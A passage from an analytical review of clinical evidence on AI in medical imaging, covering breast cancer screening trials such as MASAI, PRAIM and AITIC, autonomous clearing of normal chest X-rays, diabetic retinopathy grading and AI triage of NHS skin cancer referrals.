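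In the full MASAI trial, detection rose by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval for the rise, 9% to 51%). The figures often quoted for MASAI, 5.1 and 6.1, come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, when the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), as *Augmentation or erosion* points out. In the full trial, the AI arm had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so false alarms hardly changed. That is about one extra recall for each extra cancer, whereas the Dutch radiologists in van der Waal and colleagues' study would have had to flag about 34 more exams for each extra cancer.

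The result for interval cancers is much less certain. The AI arm had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control arm had 1.76, a difference of 11 women in total. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18, p = 0.41), so the trial is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI met its non-inferiority margin, but a trial of this size was unlikely to prove a reduction.

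Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless had "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. It also listed 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). An approximate confidence interval for the ratio of these two counts runs from 0.49 to 1.08, so this difference could also be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues present these subgroup counts as descriptive only.

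The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if just as many interval cancers follow. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, including any that are overdiagnosed, divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 out of 420 in the AI arm. If the AI arm had had 93 interval cancers, as the control arm did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, and about two-thirds of the gain would have remained.

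Screen-detected and interval cancers together totalled 420 in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm. Randomisation should have given the two arms about the same number of women with tumours, so most of the 65 extra diagnoses are probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screen, later, or never. The tumour types are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. About half of those 23 were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade.

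Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Lund University that many Swedish regions had begun to adopt the method. She said there was "a rather low bar to get started", and that the main task was connecting the software to existing IT systems. Aberdeen's experience with thresholds suggests that starting may be harder elsewhere. MASAI used one model of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, and its software failed on only 342 exams. It used Transpara 1.7, which is now out of date and was the older of the two versions that Larsen and colleagues compared.

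### Did triage or marking find the extra cancers?

MASAI had only two arms, so it can't show how much each part of the AI package contributed. Most exams in the AI arm had one reader instead of two, and that reader was given a score, sometimes marks, and an instruction to recall the top 1%.

Triage reduced the number of reads, but it almost certainly didn't directly increase the number of cancers found, because taking a reader away from an exam gives nobody a new chance to spot a tumour. Dropping those reads probably caused a few cancers to be missed, which the scores, marks and recall instruction more than made up for. Triage may have helped indirectly if radiologists read more carefully when they had fewer exams to read.

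Researchers could narrow this down by running the AI on the control arm's stored images, which they did not do during the trial, and picking out the women who would have scored 10. Exams with that score had two readers in both arms, so any difference in detection between the arms would have to come from the information the readers saw or the instruction to recall. At scores of 1 to 7, where the software drew no marks, the same comparison would show the effect of having one reader with an AI score instead of two readers without one.

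### PRAIM: when radiologists choose the AI

The German study PRAIM was much larger, with 461,818 women at 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers, but it was not randomised. Two radiologists read every exam as usual, and each could use either their ordinary software or a viewer with AI from the company Vara for any given exam. The AI viewer tagged some exams as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared if a radiologist called an exam normal when the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed a location and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

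Eisemann and colleagues counted an exam in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the AI viewer. In 59% of those exams, only one reader had used it.

Letting radiologists choose when to use the AI viewer creates a selection problem. They used it more for easy exams (59.4% of the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group). Some pairs of readers also used it far more than others, and pairs differ in how many women they recall. A simple comparison of the groups would not separate these differences from the effect of the AI.

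To correct for it, the researchers estimated how likely each exam was to end up in the AI group, given who read it and the AI's result. They then weighted each exam by its probability of being in the other group. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 800 of the 1,000 exams that the AI tagged as normal. Each of those 800 counts as 0.2 of an exam and each of the other 200 as 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 160. Exams read by a pair who always or never used the AI viewer get a weight of zero, because that pair has no exams in the other group to compare them with.

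The correction matters a great deal to the results.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

More than half of the gain in detection appears only after adjustment, which also reverses the direction of the difference in recalls. The adjustment is reasonable, and the researchers tested it in several ways. Adding age, breast density and screening round to the model did not change the 17.6% gain. A placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero, gave 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a leftover bias of several percentage points is possible. If radiologists opened the AI viewer for exams that worried them for reasons the AI's result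 didn't capture, the model would not have corrected for that.

The extra cancers found in PRAIM are also less reassuring than those found in MASAI. Ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the overall increase. Invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and detection of the highest-grade invasive cancers fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. With so many subgroups, some of these differences may be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues reported detection and recall but not interval cancers, so it isn't yet known from PRAIM whether the extra detections prevented anything.

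PRAIM helps separate the effect of triage from the effect of marking, because the AI replaced no reads. Safety-net alerts that radiologists accepted led to the detection of 204 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, though the other reader would have caught some of these anyway. It still seems likely that pointing radiologists to suspicious areas helps them find cancers even without triage, and that this explains much of the gain in MASAI too.

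### The exams that PRAIM's radiologists could have skipped

PRAIM did not reduce the number of reads. Its workload saving comes from a "fictitious scenario" that the researchers modelled afterwards, in which nobody reads the 56.7% of exams that the AI tagged as normal. In that scenario, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower.

Detection barely drops in this scenario because radiologists found only 20 cancers among the AI group's tagged exams. That count may be too low, since radiologists who used the AI viewer could see the tag, and it may have led them to overlook cancers, a form of automation bias. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged exams in the AI group, compared with 0.23 per 1,000 (25 in 107,164) in the control group, where they couldn't see the tag.

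The evidence for that is weak. A difference this large is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the two groups contained different exams. Readers in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with tagged exams, 12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8, which doesn't suggest inattention. Even so, a service planning to clear such exams should estimate how many cancers it would miss using results from readers who can't see the tag.

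### Eleven cancers in Aberdeen

GEMINI, the Aberdeen study that added an AI check after double reading, did more to keep the AI from influencing its readers. The service released the AI's result only after any arbitration, and only for flagged women whom the readers had not recalled. This live check found 11 extra cancers among 10,889 women, or about 1.0 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.8).

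De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 ways of using the AI, all chosen in advance, but only the extra check ran live. The other 16, including every one that saved work, were wholly or partly simulated. The largest simulated saving, 44% of reads, came from using the AI as second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader. This approach would have missed one cancer that double reading found. Replacing the second reader only when the AI and the first reader both called the exam normal could save 37% of reads and miss none of those cancers. These figures assume that first readers would read the same way if AI replaced the second reader.

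The AI never received images from 4,992 of the 17,421 women who attended, because an old piece of code ended the radiographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Their cancer and recall rates were similar to everyone else's, so the fault probably didn't bias the results. The AI also rejected 1,260 exams, 10.4% of those it received, as outside its intended use. These exams would always need two human readers, so counting them reduces the main workflow's saving from 31% of reads to about 28%, or from 19% to 17% if three people review each flag.

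In newer timings from GEMINI, about 90% of the extra reviews took a minute or less, roughly as long as an ordinary read. Kelly and colleagues had assumed that one arbitration takes as long as five reads. If arbitrations took only as long as one read, the saving in Warren and colleagues' study would be 42% instead of 31%. However, most of the GEMINI reviews were quick dismissals of flags that only the AI had raised, and a disagreement between two people may take longer to settle.

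Quick dismissals may also have been wrong. The reviewers decided not to recall 1,290 of the 1,345 women, in more than half of the cases because the area looked the same on an earlier mammogram. In Warren and colleagues' study, panels overruled many correct flags in similar cases. Nobody will know how many of Aberdeen's 1,290 women had cancer until the three-year follow-up is complete. However, 4 of the 11 women whose cancers the check found had already been through arbitration once, so the AI sometimes led people to change a considered decision.

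### Evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, Denmark and the United States

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, solved the problem of missing arbitration decisions in simulations on past exams. Two radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any exam the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could therefore use real decisions about the AI's flags to estimate how one radiologist plus AI would have performed. De Vries and colleagues report that this combination would have found 4% more cancers than double reading, with 4% fewer recalls. Both radiologists still read every exam, so the saving from dropping one of them was hypothetical.

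De Vries and colleagues report a comparison of results before and after AI became part of routine screening in the Danish capital region. Detection rose by 1 per 1,000, recalls fell by 20.5% and reading workload fell by 33.5%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a non-randomised study with matching figures, in which false positives fell by 32%.

These are large improvements in real use, but a before-and-after study can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed. In Aberdeen, routine double reading found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in an earlier study and 9.7 during GEMINI, a bigger rise than the Danish one even without counting the extra cancers the AI found. De Vries and colleagues suggest that pandemic delays, which lengthened the gap between screens, may be part of the reason.

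Some American clinics also use AI. One radiologist usually reads each exam there, so a multistage system that supports that reader and then sends suspicious exams to a second radiologist adds human reads, whereas MASAI reduced them. A rise in detection under such a system could come partly from the second radiologist, and would be weak evidence about whether AI can replace a reader in Europe.

### EDITH

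EDITH is designed to answer several of these questions at once. Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The registered target is 660,000 women, though news reports give the figure as nearly 700,000.

Every centre in the EDITH trial runs all three arms: AI as second reader, AI triage (the AI decides whether one or two people read an exam), and ordinary double reading. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one arm. In the triage arm, exams with a very high AI score always go to arbitration. Each centre starts with a short run-in period in which two people read every exam and can consult the AI's result while they get used to it (University of Warwick, *EDITH Participant Information Sheet*, 2026).

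The New Statesman reports that four companies are taking part. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, which covered the plans at an earlier stage, reported five. Each centre uses one randomly chosen product. With only seven or eight centres per product, differences between products will be hard to separate from differences between centres. The researchers therefore plan to run the products on past exams from the trial towards the end, to see which works best with each make of machine.

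The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The goal in the ISRCTN entry is to find at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, based on MASAI's interim analysis. Taken literally, this goal is demanding. With 220,000 women per arm and about 9 cancers per 1,000, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 0.6 per 1,000, so the observed gain would have to be almost 1.6 to show that the true gain was at least 1. MASAI's final gain was 1.4. The researchers may instead mean that they want the trial to be able to detect a gain of one per 1,000, which it easily could.

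Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, told the BBC, as cited by The New Statesman, that the technology must not cause needless recalls or the overdiagnosis of mild disease. EDITH will record the size, type and grade of the cancers it finds, and will later record interval cancers. Readers in the triage arm will see the AI's opinion, so the trial won't separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing readers that opinion. The NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the current method, according to a Cambridge University announcement reported in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026).

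The registry entry gives May 2026 as the planned start of enrolment and July 2029 as the planned end of the study. Recruitment began about six months late, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve women over the next three years. On that schedule, the main analysis could not come before late 2029, and the last women would reach three years of follow-up in late 2032.

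The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomed the start of recruitment to EDITH but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Its president, Katharine Halliday, had made the same point in *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, citing a projected 40% shortfall of consultant radiologists by 2028. In its latest census, the College moves that forecast to 2030, about when services could first act on EDITH's main results.

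## Letting AI clear exams that no clinician sees

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes the AITIC study in Córdoba, Spain, which tested letting AI clear exams without a radiologist. MASAI, PRAIM and the Aberdeen study either simulated this step or avoided it. Between March 2022 and January 2024, the mammograms of 31,301 women went through two processes in parallel. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, cleared the exams it scored as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Because two people read every exam in the first process, no woman depended on the AI alone.

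### The cancers AITIC's AI strategy missed

Double reading the same exams let AITIC's researchers count missed cancers without waiting for symptoms or the next screen. This paired design also removes chance differences between two groups of women, which matter a lot when the counts are small.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a summary by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and double reading missed 54. That difference of 43 doesn't match the trial's detection rates. The rates were 7.3 per 1,000 with the AI strategy and 6.3 with double reading, or about 228 and 197 cancers, a difference of roughly 30. Both sets of figures could be right if the 11 were all in cleared exams and the radiologists using AI missed another 13 or so in the exams they read, but the company doesn't break down the 11.

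If all 11 missed cancers were in cleared exams, those exams contained 5% to 6% of the cancers that double reading found. The AI cleared about 19,900 exams, so the service would save about 3,600 reads for each cancer missed. The Dutch second readers described earlier found an extra cancer in every 1,200 reads, so the reads that AITIC's AI would remove find cancers at about a third of that rate. Of the missed cancers, 91% had been spotted by only one of the two readers, so a service with one reader per exam would probably have missed about half of them anyway.

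This count leaves out tumours that neither process found. Elías-Cabot and colleagues' main outcomes were workload, detection and recall, and the published results do not yet show how many interval cancers followed the cleared exams. Once published, those figures can show how many women with cleared exams had a cancer that two radiologists also failed to find. They won't compare the two strategies as MASAI's did, because every woman's exam went through both, and a cancer that either one found could not become an interval cancer.

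### Fewer reads but more recalls

Workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and failed the trial's non-inferiority test. Allegretto reported that recall had passed, which is wrong according to the trial's abstract. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found about 30 more cancers, or roughly seven extra recalls per extra cancer, compared with about one in MASAI.

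Clearing an exam can't find a cancer or cause a recall, so both increases must have come from the third of exams that radiologists read with AI support. Because AITIC tested clearing and support together, the gain from support hides any loss from clearing. A service that gave readers the same support on every exam might have found the extra cancers and some of the 11 as well, but it wouldn't have reduced the number of reads.

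Some of the extra cancers may also be overdiagnosed. According to ScreenPoint Medical, the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers, and a higher share of its invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing kind.

Almost all of the trial's increase in cancer detection and recall came from standard mammography, which takes flat images, rather than tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and combines them into thin layers. In the 17,333 standard exams, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points, or about 28 more cancers and 225 more recalls. Neither changed significantly in the 13,968 tomosynthesis exams. Reads fell by 62.1% for standard exams and 65.5% for tomosynthesis.

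The tomosynthesis result is the better test of clearing, because AI support didn't produce a large gain that could have hidden a loss from clearing. It suggests that radiologists could skip two-thirds of those exams and find about as many cancers. But at the trial's average rate, this part of the study would have included only about 90 cancers, so a modest loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Why hospitals can clear so few chest X-rays

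Chest X-rays are harder for AI to clear because most people who have one in hospital are already ill, and a "normal" result has to rule out dozens of conditions instead of one.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a normal report only for chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had classed 1,100 of the X-rays as abnormal and 429 as normal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but cleared only 120 of the normal ones, or 28%.

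The saving depends on two proportions:

share of all films correctly cleared = share of films that are normal × share of normal films cleared

Only 28% of the Danish films were normal, and the software could clear 28% of those, or 7.8% of all films. If 90% had been normal, the same software with the same threshold could have cleared 25% of all films. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) reports a share of 11.6% among outpatients, who are more often healthy.

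Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates is close to the opposite extreme. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) lists a study there of 1.3 million X-rays, of which only 1.5% were abnormal. A different AI would have cleared 71.5% of the X-rays, but it missed 749 of the 19,632 abnormal ones.

High sensitivity also gives an incomplete picture of safety in a hospital. ChestLink cleared 130 Danish films, and 10 (8%) were abnormal. Nine had only unremarkable findings, such as slight wear in the spine. The tenth belonged to a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, whose subtle pneumonia showed up on a CT scan five hours later. With one critical miss among 130 cleared films, the true rate of such misses could plausibly be as high as about 4%, so the study is too small to show that clearing is safe.

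### What the original reports missed

The hospitals' original reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal films, but that figure exaggerates how much chest disease radiologists miss. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, 190 of the 299 films that the reports had wrongly treated as normal had only unremarkable findings, which these hospitals do not routinely report. The article also reports that the radiologists recognised 91.8% of normal films, compared with ChestLink's 28%, so ChestLink's higher sensitivity does not make it far better overall. A radiologist could match that sensitivity by flagging almost every film, but the reports would be useless.

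The evidence on critical findings is stronger. The hospital's reports missed 39 of 597 critical films (6.5%), while ChestLink missed 1 of 617. The hospital's report had also called that one film normal, so a radiologist reading the cleared films would have added no critical findings in this sample. The AI was at least as safe as the existing service on the 130 films it cleared, though that is a small sample.

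If the AI and the radiologist both miss a pneumonia, as they did here, a larger study that treats the radiologist's report as the truth will count the film as correctly cleared.

### Moving the threshold

A hospital could clear more X-rays by accepting a slightly lower sensitivity. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes how Plesner's group tested this on 1,961 X-rays, using a commercial tool outside its approved purpose. The vendor rescaled the tool's scores for 85 kinds of finding and took the highest as the X-ray's overall score. The researchers could then set the threshold at any level.

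Lowering the required sensitivity from 99.9% to 98% raised the share of unremarkable films that the tool cleared from 24.5% to 52.7%. At 98%, it would have cleared about 385 unremarkable films, a fifth of all films in the study, along with about 25 that had remarkable findings. One of those 25 was from a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. Her radiologist had sent her for a CT scan, and at 99% sensitivity the tool would also have flagged her film.

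The reports in this study missed 158 remarkable films, which gave them a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the researchers set the AI to the same sensitivity, it missed as many films, but its mistakes were on average more serious for the patient. Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's circumstances into account, which the AI does not do. An AI with the same sensitivity as a radiologist would therefore do more harm, so it has to be more sensitive just to maintain the standard of care. At all sensitivity settings of 98% and above, the AI made fewer critical misses than the reports.

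### Deciding what counts as a miss

In Finnish primary care, ChestLink appeared to do much better. In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022), Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues ran it on 9,579 films from the city of Oulu, about half of them normal. It correctly cleared 1,692, or 17.7% of the total, and wrongly cleared nine. Four of the nine showed a slightly enlarged heart, four a slight clouding of the lungs and one a little fluid around a lung.

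The researchers reached the count of nine by reviewing cleared films whose original reports described an abnormality. There were 156 of these after they removed errors made by the software that sorted the reports. Two radiologists who co-wrote the study looked at the films again and judged 147 of the findings insignificant, overdiagnosed or otherwise unremarkable. The dismissed findings included healed rib fractures and small areas of collapsed lung. The radiologists also dismissed anything visible only from the side, because the AI had analysed only frontal images.

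Counting all 156 as misses would lower the sensitivity from 99.8% to 96.9%. Most of the 147 decisions were probably reasonable for primary care, where the X-ray is meant to rule out treatable disease. But there were no CT scans or follow-up to check them against, and one of the other authors worked for Oxipit. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the profession or its regulators should agree on a definition of "normal" before any hospital clears films this way, and that manufacturers should disclose the definition they used.

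The largest prospective British test is a silent trial. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a different commercial model, Annalise CXR Enterprise, on 63,083 adult X-rays at five NHS hospital sites for a year. It rated 12,422 X-rays as normal. About 750 of these ratings conflicted with the radiologist's report, and 412 of the conflicts were labelling errors. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly lesions that were subtle or overlapped other structures.

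The AI missed clinically significant findings on 31 of the 12,422 films it called normal, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. Storey and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% because they divide by all 63,083 films, including those the AI did not call normal. If the hospitals had cleared the films the AI called normal, they would have saved 400 radiologist reads for each significant finding lost. That is a much worse ratio than AITIC's 3,600 reads per cancer, though "clinically significant" covers many findings less serious than cancer. Storey and colleagues suggest moving such films down the reporting queue, so a radiologist would still read them and could catch the 31 later.

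AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a similarly sized British study of ChestLink. The table compares it with the other three studies. Some shares are calculated from the published counts. The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable because each team graded misses differently.

| | Films that were normal | Normal films cleared | Correctly cleared, out of all films | Significant misses among cleared films |
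|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Danish hospitals | 28% | 28% | 7.8% | 1 in 130 |
| AuntMinnie, British patients | 45% | 26.5% | 12% | 15 in about 9,800 |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, Finnish primary care | 48% | 36.4% | 17.7% | 9 in 1,701 |
| Storey and colleagues, NHS hospitals | 53% | 35% | 18.5% | 31 in 12,422 |

Vasilev and colleagues are much more optimistic in their review. They put the average share of films cleared at 42.3% across 11 studies and conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. But their average mixes different measures. For the Danish study, they used the share of normal films cleared (28%) instead of the share of all films cleared (7.8%). They also included an Indian study in which the AI cleared 99.8% of films and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

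Only two of the 11 studies were prospective. The larger, by a team at the reviewers' own Moscow centre, reports that AI sorted 54.8% of 575,549 preventive X-rays as normal with no false alarms (100% specificity). That would mean 45% of the people screened had an abnormality, whereas the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The study may have counted every film that the AI passed to a radiologist as abnormal, in which case its specificity would be 100% however many normal films the AI passed on.

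### Where ChestLink works without a radiologist

ChestLink has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report normal X-rays on its own. The clearest example of this is at Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which gives health checks to employees, drivers and people going abroad. In Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*, the clinic's head of imaging, Tomas Budrys, says that patients with a normal X-ray get the all-clear without waiting for a report, and that the software removes the work of reporting on healthy people. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* repeats the company's account. Neither gives independent results from the clinic or confirms that it still uses ChestLink this way.

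By the company's figures, ChestLink can report on 26% of the clinic's chest X-rays and 40% of the healthy ones, with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The first two figures imply that about 65% of the films are normal, which is plausible for health checks. The sensitivity is higher than the 99.1% that Plesner and colleagues measured for all abnormalities, and amounts to one missed film per 1,000 abnormal ones instead of nine.

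Other customers keep a radiologist involved. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands began working with Oxipit in 2018 and tested ChestLink on about 20,000 films. Oxipit reports that the software could clear 15% to 20% of them, but that legal reasons have kept the hospital from moving to fully autonomous reporting. In Norway, the Vestre Viken health trust began a pilot in 2025 in which ChestLink drafts normal reports for radiologists. Oxipit (2025) quotes the trust's implementation leader as calling reporting without their review a "future goal". Oxipit describes the reporting at a hospital in Cyprus as "semi-autonomous".

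The public evidence therefore points to use at only one clinic, and it comes from the clinic itself and the maker, Oxipit. The imaging company Sectra has bought Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, and could bring ChestLink to more hospitals. But certification has so far done little to change who reads the films, and patients may also be reluctant. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

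To catch the AI's mistakes, Nash and colleagues suggest random audits like those described earlier for breast screening. If the hospitals in Storey and colleagues' study had audited a tenth of the films the AI called normal, radiologists would have read about 1,240 extra films in the year and found around three of the 31 significant misses. An audit of that size would reveal a serious breakdown, but if the miss rate doubled, radiologists would find about six misses instead of three, a difference that could easily look like chance.

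Nash and colleagues also expect clearing to change radiologists' work. Those who see only difficult films may tire faster and lose their sense of what a normal film looks like, and trainees need normal films to learn from. The audit sample could also help with this.

### Retinal photographs in Scotland and the United States

Software has been clearing images for longer in screening for diabetic eye disease. High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, and people with diabetes have regular photographs taken so that doctors can treat the damage before it affects their sight. Scotland's national programme has used automated grading since the early 2010s. The software clears good-quality photographs that show no disease, and human graders read the rest.

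Philip, Fleming and colleagues had tested this approach on 6,722 patients in their 2007 paper, *The efficacy of automated "disease/no disease" grading for diabetic retinopathy*. The software caught 90.5% of patients who had any retinal disease or unusable photographs, compared with 86.5% for human graders. It correctly cleared 67.4% of the others, so nearly half of all patients would have needed no human grader. But the human graders were slightly better at catching disease that needed closer monitoring or referral, missing 0.9% of those patients compared with the software's 2.1%, so, as with the Danish X-rays, the total number of misses was a poor measure of how serious they were.

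Photographs were ungradable for 8.2% of patients, which was a large part of the problem. An eye with a cataract may produce a blurred image in which no disease is visible, and a system that treated "nothing found" as "normal" would clear it. The Scottish software checks image quality first and sends poor images to a person. In the 2007 test, it caught 99.8% of the ungradable cases, compared with 95.7% for human graders.

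The same software failed in England, where screening takes two photographs of each eye rather than the one taken in Scotland. Tufail, Rudisill and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, ran it on images from 20,258 patients. It classed every patient as either diseased or ungradable, apparently because it couldn't process the second photograph. This failure was safe because the software would have cleared nobody, but using it would have saved no work.

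The American system IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, gives its result in a primary care clinic with no eye specialist involved. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Among the 819 people in the main analysis, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more than mild diabetic eye disease, above the preset minimums of 85% and 82.5%.

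IDx-DR could grade the images of 96.1% of participants. If the photographs are too poor to grade, staff retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and a patient whose images still fail goes to an eye specialist. The quoted sensitivity covers only participants whose images the system could grade.

A sensitivity of 87.2% means that about one in eight people with the disease got a negative result, which would be far too many for clearing chest X-rays. That miss rate is easier to accept for diabetic eye disease because the disease usually develops slowly and patients with a negative result return for another test in a year, whereas a chest X-ray taken for symptoms has no scheduled repeat that could catch a mistake. Many Americans with diabetes also skip their yearly eye exam, so for them IDx-DR doesn't replace an exam, while AITIC's AI would replace two radiologists.

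## Sorting suspected skin cancer referrals in the NHS

Patients referred for suspected skin cancer have a mark or lump that has worried a GP, so cancer is much more common among them than among women attending for a mammogram. In England, GPs send these patients to dermatologists on an urgent pathway, and the NHS aims to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. The main assessment of AI on this pathway is *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. The assessment reports that UK dermatology services get 1.2 million referrals from GPs a year. About 60% are urgent, and only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. According to comments in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, the 6% includes melanoma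 and squamous cell carcinoma but not basal cell carcinoma, which is more common but rarely spreads.

Dermatologists used to see all patients referred with suspected skin cancer in person. Many services now use teledermatology, in which a nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer takes pictures through a dermatoscope (a magnifying lens for examining skin) and a dermatologist reads them remotely.

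DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, scores the pictures before any dermatologist sees them. It labels each lesion as one of three skin cancers, a pre-cancerous or atypical type, or benign. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM uses the most serious label. A patient whose lesion is labelled benign leaves the urgent pathway and gets the result with advice on when to seek help again. For the other patients, an NHS dermatologist looks at the pictures and decides whether to discharge them, book a routine appointment or keep them on the urgent list.

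DERM has a class III CE mark, the highest class for a medical device. *Patient perspectives of artificial intelligence as a medical device* notes that DERM previously had a lower UK certification, class IIa.

### DERM against dermatologists

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists. Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, tested it against remote reading by dermatologists at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London. The earlier DERM-003 study tested it against dermatologists seeing patients in person. The table gives the results as NICE reports them.

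| | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Dermatologists reading remotely | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| DERM, in DERM-003 | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| Dermatologists in person, in DERM-003 | 93.8% | 77.4% |

The first comparison included few cancers. Its percentages and confidence intervals are consistent with a total of 67, of which DERM missed four and the dermatologists missed two. DERM and the dermatologists each missed one of the seven melanomas. One of the study's authors told NICE that the study had convincingly proved DERM's specificity to be better, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

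DERM-003 treated a single dermatologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis for lesions without a biopsy, which NICE's committee saw as a risk of bias. The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. This is weaker than a finding of non-inferiority, because neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent.

There are more data from live use. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals. Among 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 95.0% to 100%, depending on the version. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out in a commentary on the paper that the developer had changed the algorithm partway through. Some of the paper's authors worked for Skin Analytics.

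The company also gave NICE data on 85,955 lesions from NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023. Only 27,747 were suitable for measuring sensitivity, because the others lacked a final outcome, came from outside hospital services or were assessed by an older version of DERM. DERM caught 97% of the cancers, missing 100 of 3,708, and 95% of the melanomas, missing 33 of 664.

NHS England, which runs the health service, argued that NICE should look at negative predictive value instead. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, pooled studies of how well dermatologists rule out melanoma. The resulting figures were 98.9% for dermatologists in person and 99.8% for DERM. About 2.5% of the patients had melanoma, so discharging everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. For every 1,000 people discharged, the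 figures equate to 11 melanomas for dermatologists and 2 for DERM. That gap still looks large, but the figures come from different groups of patients, and a system that discharges fewer people can more easily reach a high value.

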